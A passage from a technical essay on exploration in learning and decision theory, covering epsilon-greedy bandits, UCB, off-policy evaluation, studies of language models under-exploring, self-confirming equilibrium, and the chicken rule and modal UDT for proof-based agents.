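Unlike player 2 in the entry game, a reinforcement learner can generate its own experience. It acts, receives a reward, revises its estimates and acts again, often millions of times, so it loses little by testing an action that looks bad. Epsilon-exploration, which engineers usually call epsilon-greedy, does this by picking a random action with a small probability, epsilon, at each step and otherwise picking the action with the highest estimated value.

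### Two arms and one wrong estimate

An epsilon-greedy learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each action a. At every step it does the following:

1. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks one of all the available actions at random, each with equal probability.
2. It receives a reward r and replaces Q(a) with Q(a) + (r − Q(a)) / N(a), where N(a) is the number of times it has taken action a so far. This makes Q(a) the average of the rewards from a.

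The estimates for all other actions stay as they were.

In a bandit with two arms, suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5 and arm B always gives 1, but the learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for A and 0 for B. If ε is zero, the learner never explores, so it pulls A for ever and loses 0.5 a step relative to B. This is the self-fulfilling expectation from the five-and-ten problem. If ε is 0.1, the learner picks an arm at random a tenth of the time, so it pulls B with probability 0.05 at each step and takes 20 steps on average to try it. That one pull raises the estimate for B to 1, and the learner now prefers B. It still pulls A with probability 0.05 at each step, so it loses 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 a step on average for ever.

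With a smaller ε, the learner takes longer to find B but loses less afterwards. Over T steps, it loses about 1/ε before it finds B and about εT/4 afterwards. For 10,000 steps, the best choice is ε = 0.02, with a total loss of about 100, compared with 260 for ε = 0.1 and 5,000 for a learner that never explores. The best ε therefore depends on how many steps the learner will take, as the commenters on bandits in the first section suspected.

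When rewards vary, one try may not be enough. Suppose B gives a reward of 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. A learner that tries each arm once and then acts greedily has an even chance of getting nothing from B and dropping it for good. With epsilon-exploration, the learner keeps trying B occasionally.

### How long exploration must go on

In most tasks, the results of an action depend on the agent's situation, or state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. It estimates the total reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a, receives r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

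Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, α is the step size, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, in a finite problem with bounded rewards, these estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 under two conditions. The agent must take every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state-action pair must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A constant ε meets the first condition if the agent can always return to every state, which a trap would prevent.

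But an agent with a constant ε keeps making random choices after it has learned all it needs. A designer can instead shrink ε slowly. If ε is 1/t at step t, the bandit learner pulls B at random with probability 1/(2t). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the learner is certain to pull B infinitely often, even though ε goes to zero. Satinder Singh and colleagues called such schedules "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" in 2000. If ε is 1/t² instead, the expected number of random pulls of B over all time is only about 0.8, and the learner has a 36 per cent chance of never trying B.

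Convergence in the limit does not bound how much reward the agent loses on the way. Regret measures this loss as the expected reward from always taking the best action minus the expected reward the agent gets. With a constant ε, regret grows in proportion to time. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that on bandits with noisy payoffs, any algorithm that does well on every such problem must have regret that grows at least logarithmically with time, and several methods achieve this rate. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, logarithmic regret roughly doubles, while the regret from a constant ε grows about a thousandfold.

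One of these methods, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payoff and pulls the arm with the highest total. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n) for an arm with n pulls by step t. At step 1,000, an arm with 10 pulls gets a bonus of 1.18 and one with 500 pulls gets 0.17. An arm with no pulls comes first, so UCB tries B immediately. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It tries an arm often while the arm might still be the best, and rarely once the evidence is against it. Epsilon-greedy gives as many random pulls to an arm with a clearly low average as to one it has hardly tried. It can also reach logarithmic regret if ε shrinks like 1/t, but the designer needs some idea of how far apart the arms' average payoffs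 are.

UCB makes no random choices except to break ties. Pulling B corrects the learner's estimate of B, and randomness is only one way to make the learner pull it.

### Judging a policy from another policy's record

Random choices also let an analyst estimate how well a different policy would have done without running it, which is called off-policy evaluation. Suppose the recorded policy took action a with probability b(a), and the policy being judged would take it with probability π(a). The analyst multiplies each recorded reward by the weight π(a)/b(a) and averages the results over all steps, so an action that is rare in the record but common under π gets more weight. On average b(a) cancels, and the estimate equals the expected reward under π.

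This works only if b(a) is positive wherever π(a) is, a requirement called positivity. If the recorded policy never took an action, the record contains no rewards for it, and no weighting can make up for that. A UCB learner's record has this problem because the learner takes one action with probability 1 at each step.

Suppose the epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 still prefers A, and an analyst wants to know what "always pull B" would earn. Each pull of B has weight 1/0.05 = 20 and each pull of A has weight zero. A step therefore contributes 20 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The mean is 1, which is correct, but the variance is 20² × 0.05 − 1 = 19, even though B's payoff never varies. After 100 steps the standard error is about 0.44, and it takes 10,000 steps to bring it down to 0.04. (Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of steps gives exactly 1 here as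 soon as B appears once, but it introduces some bias in general.)

With ε = 0.001, the weight is 2,000 and the variance is 1,999. In the first section, the conditional expectation stayed correct however small ε became, so someone who knows all the probabilities can let ε approach zero. But estimating the expectation from data takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε.

### Ten unusual moves in a row

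Exploration is much harder when an action pays off only as part of a plan. Suppose a reward comes only after ten specific moves, the learner prefers a different move at each step, and one wrong move ends the attempt. If it makes each required move with probability 0.05, it completes the plan with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Importance weights multiply in the same way, so one record of the completed plan would have a weight of 20¹⁰, about 10 trillion.

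*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds that show this dependence. It measures how easily a learner's random deviations can reveal that its current policy is not the best. In the worst case, its bound on the number of attempts grows like (A/ε)ᴴ, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of moves. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and ten moves, that is again 20¹⁰.

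Yet epsilon-greedy is popular and works well on many problems. Dann and colleagues suggest that this is because the learner only has to find a policy better than its present one, which may be close by, rather than stumble on the best policy. Suppose each correct move in the ten-move plan brings a small reward of its own. The learner finds the first move after about 20 attempts and adopts it. Most later attempts reach the second move, which it finds in the same way. If one success is enough to adopt each move, the learner learns the whole plan in about 255 attempts on average.

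Independent random actions test small departures from what the agent already does. They show what happens if the agent makes one odd move and then returns to its usual policy, but the results of following a different policy throughout can be very different. Some designers make each random choice last for several steps, which helps if the right plan repeats the same move. Other methods plan their exploration, for example by treating uncertainty about a distant state as a reason to go there. But for learners with large neural networks, Dann and colleagues report that nobody knows how to efficiently run the methods that have good worst-case guarantees.

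### Do language models explore when they act?

A language model working as an agent usually has no ε. It samples its next words from the probabilities it assigns them, given the instructions and the record of the task so far, so it explores only if it has learned to. In recent experiments, models often settled on an option too early.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model 50 pulls on each of 64 bandits. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65 per cent, even when they reasoned in writing before each choice. The models did most of this exploration in the first ten steps. The researchers also asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute its scores and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87 per cent of its written calculations. After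 a correct calculation, it pulled the arm that UCB recommended 21 per cent of the time and the best arm among those it had already tried 58 per cent of the time.

Making a model's sampling more random is a poor substitute for exploration. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on two-armed bandits. When the arms were equally good and sampling was nearly deterministic, the models switched arms after only 3 to 9 per cent of losses. When one arm was clearly better, Gemini 2.5 chose it 98 per cent of the time with nearly deterministic sampling but only 65 per cent of the time with highly random sampling. The extra random choices went to the worse arm, which the model had little reason to recheck.

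An agent that settles early on a good option can miss a better one. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested models on a tree in which some branches give high rewards at first and then level off, while others start low and rise to the highest rewards. A model can look up rewards only at points next to those it has already visited. With 36 look-ups, GPT-5 found 58 per cent of the maximum reward, while a few lines of code that chose the next point at random, favouring promising branches, found 94 per cent. With 60 look-ups, the scores were 77 and 97 per cent. Reasoning did not necessarily help: with 36 look-ups, GPT-5 mini scored 67 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. Dividing the look-ups among several independent runs improved the models' results, although the researchers prove that this cannot beat the best strategy for a single run.

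A model may also intend to explore and fail to do so. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, choose batches of experiments from seven existing sets of laboratory data. The models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, but this stated intention did not correlate with how rare their choices were or how much those choices differed from earlier ones. They picked options with low uncertainty more often than any of the statistical methods tested, which included epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Akke and colleagues attribute this to the record of past experiments in the prompt, because the models chose candidates close to those already listed. Removing the record restored exploration. The models still beat the best statistical method on two of the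 seven datasets, where their knowledge of chemistry may have made up for a narrow search.

Training can change this behaviour. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model by reinforcement learning, a bonus of one point for each untried arm raised the share of arms it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Training on examples of UCB's choices brought the model's regret close to UCB's. Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so the size of the gap may have changed.

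### Training a model on its own attempts

The same problem arises during training. In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt fails, the scores are equal and those attempts don't change the model. An epsilon-greedy learner tries each action with a probability of at least ε/A, but sampling from the model's own policy sets no such minimum. An action with a probability of one in a million has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100,000 attempts.

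*QuestA* (2025) proves this formally. If every correct solution lies among outputs whose total probability is below some small δ, then training on the order of 1/δ samples has a constant chance of never updating the model. Choosing each word at random with probability ε would hardly help. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the random choice gives any particular word a probability of one in a million, and a solution may need hundreds of specific words. *QuestA* instead adds hints to the question, which make a correct solution likely enough to appear.

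*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment on a rare but useful action. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million simple puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80 per cent of the time, but in 5 per cent of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, there is a 57 per cent chance that the lock has changed, so the player should switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning with 102,400 attempts per run.

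When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training even cut the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key. Success depended on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched and won. A run had even odds of learning the switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had been too rare for any run to learn before.

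The experiment also shows that a learner need not try an action in every situation to learn to use it there. Runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine rules in the test. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A table of Q-values could not do this, because each entry changes only when the agent tries that action in that situation. A neural network can apply what it learned in one situation to another, though it may be wrong to do so.

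In larger models, training often makes solutions that were already possible much more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), training raised a model's success on a leg-counting puzzle from 4 to 28 per cent with one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, however, the untrained model solved 40 per cent and the trained one only 30, so training had also made some correct answers harder to reach. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) starts from problems that the base model fails to solve in 1,024 attempts, and finds that reinforcement learning enables it to solve only a modest number of them. The paper attributes this to limited exploration, since models that learn from a stronger teacher's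 solutions do better.

### Players who experiment on one another

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes where play can settle when every player in a game learns from experience. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens on the path of play, but they may be false about what would happen off it.

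In the entry game, suppose player 2 would answer l but player 1 believes that he would answer r. She stays out, gets 2 and sees nothing that contradicts her belief. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because she could get 3 by playing L, but it can last forever. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such off-path beliefs "superstitions" and show how they can also mislead a government about the effects of an economic policy. Players who know each other's payoffs can rule out some superstitions, and Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine build this knowledge into a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium. It would not correct player 1's belief in the entry game, because r is a sensible reply to R.

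A patient player might enter to see what happens. From the outside, this deliberate experiment looks like one of Selten's trembles, but how often it happens depends on the player's reasons for trying it. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, use this idea to derive restrictions on the relative rates of trembles. In their main example, a food critic and an ordinary diner each choose between visiting a restaurant and eating pizza at home, while the restaurant chooses good or cheap ingredients. Cheap ingredients raise the restaurant's payoff by 1 per customer but lower it by 5 through lost reputation if the critic comes. Both customers dislike cheap ingredients, and the critic gets an extra benefit from any visit because she is paid for her review.

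In one proper equilibrium, both customers stay at home and the restaurant plans to use cheap ingredients, which is its best plan if it believes an unexpected customer is almost certainly the diner. But the critic has more reason to visit than the diner, whatever the restaurant does. Compared with cheap ingredients, good ones earn the restaurant 4 more if the critic comes alone and 1 less if the diner does, so it should choose them whenever the critic trembles more than a quarter as often as the diner. If the critic experiments at least as often as the diner, the bad equilibrium disappears.

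To justify that comparison, Fudenberg and He model people who play the same role many times against a fixed population and see only their own payoffs. Each person scores every strategy based on her experience with it and plays the one with the highest score. The score may be the Gittins index, which is optimal for a patient player who discounts the future, or a version of UCB. They prove that the critic visits the restaurant at least as often over her lifetime as the diner does, if both start with the same beliefs about it and are equally patient. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, a later version of the paper, extend the result to another simple learning rule. They acknowledge not having shown that the restaurant would learn to respond to these experiments as their equilibrium predicts.

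The theorem applies to games in which trying one strategy reveals nothing about the payoffs of another. It does not cover the entry game, because either way of entering would show player 1 how player 2 replies. If she enters only to learn this, she should choose the way with the higher expected payoff. If she thinks he will answer l with probability q, she expects 3q from L and 1 − q from R, so R is better when q is below 1/4. She then experiments with R, which gives player 2 a reason to answer r. If q is above 1/4, she experiments with L, which gives him a reason to answer l. The ratio of trembles, which game theorists had to assume, therefore depends on what player 1 believed before she had any experience.

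One player's experiments can also be too rare to make experimenting worthwhile for the next. Fudenberg and He describe a three-player centipede game that Fudenberg and Levine analysed in 2006. Players 1 and 2 both end the game as soon as they can, although player 2 would do better to pass the move to player 3. Player 2 gets to move only when a player 1 passes as an experiment. If that is rare enough, even a very patient player 2 has little reason to find out what player 3 would do, because he would seldom get to use the answer. Both players can keep ending the game early forever, an outcome that Selten's trembles rule out.

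## How does the chicken rule stop an agent from proving what it will do?

Player 1 in the entry game has to enter to learn how player 2 replies. An agent that has the complete program of its environment, including its own program, doesn't need to experiment, because it can try to prove what would happen if it took each action. Researchers studied such agents as a model of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 for Newcomblike problems. A UDT agent considers what would follow if its algorithm returned a given action everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor.

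Let A be the action that the agent's program returns and U the utility that the universe's program returns. The agent reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do. For each action a, it looks for a utility u such that the system proves

A = a → U = u,

or "if the agent takes a, the utility is u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

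The arrow is weaker than "if" in ordinary speech. The whole statement is true whenever A = a is false, whatever U is. So if the system proves that the agent does not take the 5, it also proves that taking the 5 brings 5 dollars, that it brings nothing, and that it brings a million dollars. The ratio formula gives no answer about an action the agent is certain not to take, but a proof search can prove any answer, and the agent acts on the first one it finds. A spurious proof is a valid proof about an action's consequences that works only because the agent does not take the action.

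### How a proof searcher takes the 5 dollars

Spurious proofs do damage because of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "there is a proof of P", the theorem states that any system that proves □P → P also proves P. Even a good system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway, although □P → P means only that the system's proofs of P are reliable.

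The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or □L → P. Suppose the system proves □P → P. It can then reason that if L is provable, □L → P and □L are both provable, so P is provable and therefore true. This establishes □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can then also prove □L, and P follows.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how the theorem can lead an agent to take the 5. Suppose the agent tests possible utilities for each bill in a fixed order, starting with 5 dollars for the 5 and with nothing for the 10. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument about the agent:

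1. The universe's program shows that taking the 5 brings 5 dollars, and the agent finds a proof of this.
2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the 5.
3. Then there is a proof that it does not take the 10.
4. So there is a proof that taking the 10 brings nothing.
5. The agent finds that proof before any other proof about the 10.
6. It compares 5 dollars with nothing and takes the 5.

The argument shows that if there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, then it takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. The agent then takes the 5, and "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is vacuously true because the agent never takes the 10.

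Step 5 depends on the order of the search. There is also a proof that the 10 brings 10 dollars, and an agent that found it first would take the 10. Going from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds this proof first" therefore requires a proof in arithmetic of the order in which the agent searches. (Step 1 requires the same for the 5.) Without that requirement, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove that the agent also takes the 10, which would be a contradiction.

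Taking the $10 by default does not prevent the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 brings more. Let P be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes P true. So P has a proof by Löb's theorem, and an agent that searches long enough always takes the $5.

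Checking shorter proofs first helps in this problem because the ordinary proofs about the two bills are very short. But a more complicated universe makes the ordinary proofs longer, while a spurious proof doesn't have to deal with the complications. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, considers a universe that runs a long calculation before paying out 10. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then choose the action worth 5. If the long calculation paid out nothing instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice for a spurious reason.

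The same post describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The other program searches for a proof that the action worth 5 is the best. If such a proof exists, the agent takes that action and the claim comes true, so by Löb's theorem the proof does exist. Checking it for errors does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

### The rule and its two lemmas

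Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presented an agent that avoids these proofs. It has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program eventually stops. A program that searches for a proof of a statement, and stops when it finds one, will halt exactly when the statement is provable. The agent can therefore use the oracle to find out what a formal system S proves. It follows this procedure:

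1. If S proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that S proves A = a → U = u. If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Slepnev calls it playing chicken with the universe, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The rule came from Vladimir Nesov, who recalled in the comments that he had worked it out in about April 2011, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

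Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. Action 1 is to take only the opaque box, and action 2 is to take both boxes. The universe's program runs the agent's program twice, first to predict its choice and fill the opaque box accordingly, and then to get its actual choice. The outcome follows from two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. S can prove both statements from the universe's program without examining the agent's, because the prediction and the action are the same value A.

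**Lemma 2.** S does not prove any other utility for either action. Suppose S proved A = 1 → U = 42. By Lemma 1, S also proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000. U cannot have both values, so S proves A ≠ 1. The chicken rule then makes the agent return 1, so S has proved something false, which is impossible because S is sound. The same argument works for action 2.

The agent therefore compares a million dollars with a thousand and takes one box. For similar reasons, it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the rule blocks the Löbian argument after step 3. If there were a proof that the agent does not take the 10, the agent would take the 10, so it can no longer be proved in arithmetic that the agent takes the 5.

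A comment under Slepnev's post gives a more general explanation. S never proves A ≠ a, so adding the assumption A = a to S doesn't create a contradiction. Each action therefore has a consistent theory of its consequences, even though the agent takes only one action. Similarly, giving every action a positive probability keeps the ratio formula defined for each one.

Slepnev at first wrote that a proof of A ≠ 1 would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. The difference depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions. If arithmetic proved that the agent avoids the first action it checks, it could also prove that the agent finds that proof and takes the action, which is a contradiction. For a later action, arithmetic would also have to prove that the agent gets past the earlier checks. That requires proving that arithmetic is consistent, and by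 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) shows that an agent with two actions never triggers the rule under a slightly stronger assumption, that Peano arithmetic remains consistent when one adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### What the agent cannot know about itself

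The rule involves no randomness and never fires if S is sound, so it doesn't make the agent act any worse. But it limits the agent's self-knowledge, because S can never prove which action the agent will take. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory, since the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and leaves open whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own program.

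Other people can still predict the agent. Some of Slepnev's readers wondered how he could prove that the agent takes one box if no such proof is possible. His proof assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself. Someone using a stronger system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, can prove what an agent limited to Peano arithmetic will do.

The rule is also harmless only if the axioms are true. Suppose a designer adds the axiom "the agent never presses the red button" to reassure the agent, and that this might have been true without the rule. S now proves that the agent does not press the button, so the rule makes the agent press it without considering the consequences.

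An agent on an ordinary computer has no oracle, but it only needs to avoid predicting its action until it has decided. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) gives a version of the rule for this case. If the ordinary proofs about the actions have length L or less, and the agent looks at proofs in order of length, then a spurious proof can mislead the agent only if that proof is also no longer than L. Combined with the ordinary proof about the same action, it would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent does not take that action. So the agent first searches all proofs up to that length. If it finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action. If the system is sound, the agent finds no such proof, so there are no spurious proofs of length L or less.

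The designer has to know L in advance. One reader objected that L might grow with the length of this check, because the check is part of the program that the proofs are about. Nesov agreed that it could. This does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where the ordinary proofs do not depend on the agent's program.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule misses proofs about things that merely accompany an action. Imagine an agent that pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to choose that number. A brain scan might make it possible to prove that the agent will picture 5 without proving anything about its choice. If the agent took the 10, it would picture 10, which contradicts the scan. From that contradiction, one can prove any payoff for taking the 10.

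This objection fails against Slepnev's agent, because the same facts prove that the agent does not take the 10, and the oracle covers every proof that exists, written down or not. The objection does apply to an agent that stops checking too early, which is why Nesov's check has to extend beyond 2L. The post also calls the rule a hack, because it removes a contradiction without saying how to construct counterfactuals. That complaint is fairer, since Slepnev's agent gives up if S cannot connect some action with any utility, and Slepnev had no good solution for games between agents with different programs.

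### The only safe search order

Since the Löbian argument depends on the search order, a better order might seem to make the chicken rule unnecessary. Benson-Tilsen examines this possibility for a simple class of agents, under the following assumptions:

- The agent has finitely many actions, and its universe is deterministic and fully known. The payoff depends only on the action, not on the program that chose it.
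- Peano arithmetic is sound and can prove the true payoff of the action that the agent takes, and of every other action.
- The agent has a halting oracle for provability. For each action, it goes through a list of possible utilities and records the first one that arithmetic can prove for that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, using a fixed rule for ties.
- The agent knows these lists, so arithmetic can reason about its search.

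For each action, such an agent records either the true utility or the first utility on the action's list. It can record a false utility only if there is a proof that it does not take the action. That proof lets it prove every utility on the list, so it records the one it tests first. Its choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry on each list.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the 5 if the list for the 5 starts with 5 dollars and the list for the 10 starts with nothing. If both lists start with nothing, the choice depends on the rule for ties. Suppose ties go to the 5. If there were a proof that the agent avoids the 10, the agent would record nothing for the 10 and at least as much for the 5, so it would take the 5. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent takes the 5. If ties go to the 10, the agent takes the 10.

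Benson-Tilsen proves that a designer who knows only the possible actions and payoffs has just one way to guarantee that the agent takes the best action, which is to start each action's list of utilities with the highest possible utility, or with an infinite value if there is no highest one. If the agent then proved that it would avoid some action, that action would look unbeatable and the agent would take it despite the proof, which is the chicken rule in another form. If one action's list starts lower than the others, then for some possible payoffs the agent provably avoids that action, however much it is worth.

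The theorem compares different orders for one kind of search, so the title of the corollary, "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win", is much broader than the result. The theorem does not cover agents that define counterfactuals in some other way, or agents that cannot determine everything their axioms imply. Benson-Tilsen calls the result only "some small evidence" that agents who know all the logical consequences of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

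### Searching from the best outcome down

Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, later found a version of the agent without a separate chicken step. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) describes it in provability logic, which treats "it is provable that" as a logical operator. An algorithm can decide which statements are theorems of this logic, so computing the agent's action doesn't require an oracle. The agent, known as modal UDT, starts with the best outcome and checks each action in turn for a proof in arithmetic that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action that has such a proof. If there is none, it moves on to the next best outcome, and so on. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

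In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT first looks for an action that provably leads to "I get 10 dollars". It can prove that taking the 10 does, so it never considers the claim that taking the 10 brings nothing. A spurious proof could mislead it only by making the 5 look too good. If it first found a proof that taking the 5 brings 10 dollars, it would take the 5 and, since arithmetic is sound, actually receive 10 dollars. The universe's program rules this out, so the agent can't find such a proof. The UCB algorithm benefits from optimism in a similar way, because a learner that overestimates an arm pulls it and discovers the error.

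In the comments, Slepnev wrote that the chicken rule was gone and that he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Abram Demski thought the rule was still implicit. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and so would want to take it. Benson-Tilsen's theorem supports Demski's reading, because searching from the best outcome down amounts to putting the best outcome at the top of every list.

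Under the implicit rule, modal UDT can sometimes prove what it will do, which an agent with the explicit rule never can. Fallenstein noted that spurious proofs can exist for modal UDT when they do no harm. If the agent checks the 10 before the 5, arithmetic can reproduce the search and prove that the agent takes the 10. It can then also prove that taking the 5 would bring 10 dollars, but the agent has already made the right choice. Slepnev accepted Fallenstein's correction that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

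*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any other agent that can be described in the same logic, on problems where the payoff provably depends only on the action. Modal UDT does at least as well as the other agent if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action that agent takes and what outcome it gets. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome down. If it reaches the other agent's outcome, it can prove that the other agent's action leads there, so it stops at that outcome or a better one. According to a comment under the post, Fallenstein checked that the result also holds for the version with an explicit chicken step. The result does not cover problems where the payoff depends on what the agent can prove about itself, such as Fallenstein's own counterexample and the Troll Bridge problem.

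### A small random chance instead

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats the chicken rule as the counterpart of epsilon-exploration for agents that search for proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested a more direct equivalent, giving the agent a very low probability of picking a random action. Someone replied that researchers had already discussed this idea on a mailing list, and that it would work only if the agent's copies used correlated random numbers, which is not very realistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

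The commenter then proposed using the randomness only in the proofs, much as Selten used trembles only in the analysis. One would assume that each agent has a small, independent probability p of acting at random, and find the limits of the conditional probabilities as p goes to zero. The commenter calculated that this would lead the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The person who replied accepted this if the two runs of the agent's program always go wrong together, but doubted it if they go wrong independently.

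The doubt was justified. Suppose the agent intends to take both boxes, and each run of its program, including the predictor's, independently returns "one box" with probability p/2. The opaque box then contains the million with probability p/2, whichever choice the agent makes. With p = 0.01, the agent expects 5,000 dollars from taking one box and 6,000 from taking both. If it intends to take one box, the figures are 995,000 and 996,000. Taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 dollars in either case, however small p is. But if the two runs always go wrong together and in the same way, the agent gets 1,000,000 dollars for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both.

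The chicken rule requires no assumption about how errors are correlated. In Slepnev's model, A = 1 is a statement about what the agent's program returns, so it applies to both the prediction and the action. A random slip, by contrast, affects only one run of the program.

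## How do exploration steps extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities?

The chicken rule suits an agent that can prove what each action would lead to. An agent with less time has to guess at facts that a longer calculation would settle, and its guesses about an action can go wrong even if it is only nearly certain that it won't take that action. An exploration step deals with this through a clause that makes the agent take an action either at random or whenever it is too sure that it won't.

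### Prices for unproved statements

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives an everyday case of guessing at a mathematical fact. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers a bet on whether the number is prime. The plate contains all the information needed to answer, but few people can do the calculation in their heads. They can check that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and primes of that size are fairly rare, so 22 per cent is a reasonable estimate. (The number is 271 × 28,099.)

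*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) produces such estimates with a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A slow theorem-prover adds proved statements to a public list. The traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

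Suppose the market keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover lists the statement, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market, because its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are not. A market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is a logical inductor. They proved that a computable algorithm can run one, and that its prices reflect patterns long before the statements are proved. For example, if nobody can quickly predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

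These guarantees hold only in the long run. A market remains a logical inductor even if its prices are nonsense on any finite number of days. Because the theory guarantees nothing about a single decision, researchers apply it to an agent that faces a similar problem every day.

The agent also needs prices for "B, given that I do A". The market gets them from the usual ratio, p = P(A and B) / P(A). A trader can bet on B at this price by buying one share of "A and B" and selling p shares of A, which costs nothing overall. The result depends on what happens:

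- If A and B are both true, the trader gains 1 − p.
- If A is true and B is false, it loses p.
- If A is false, all the shares are worthless and nobody gains or loses.

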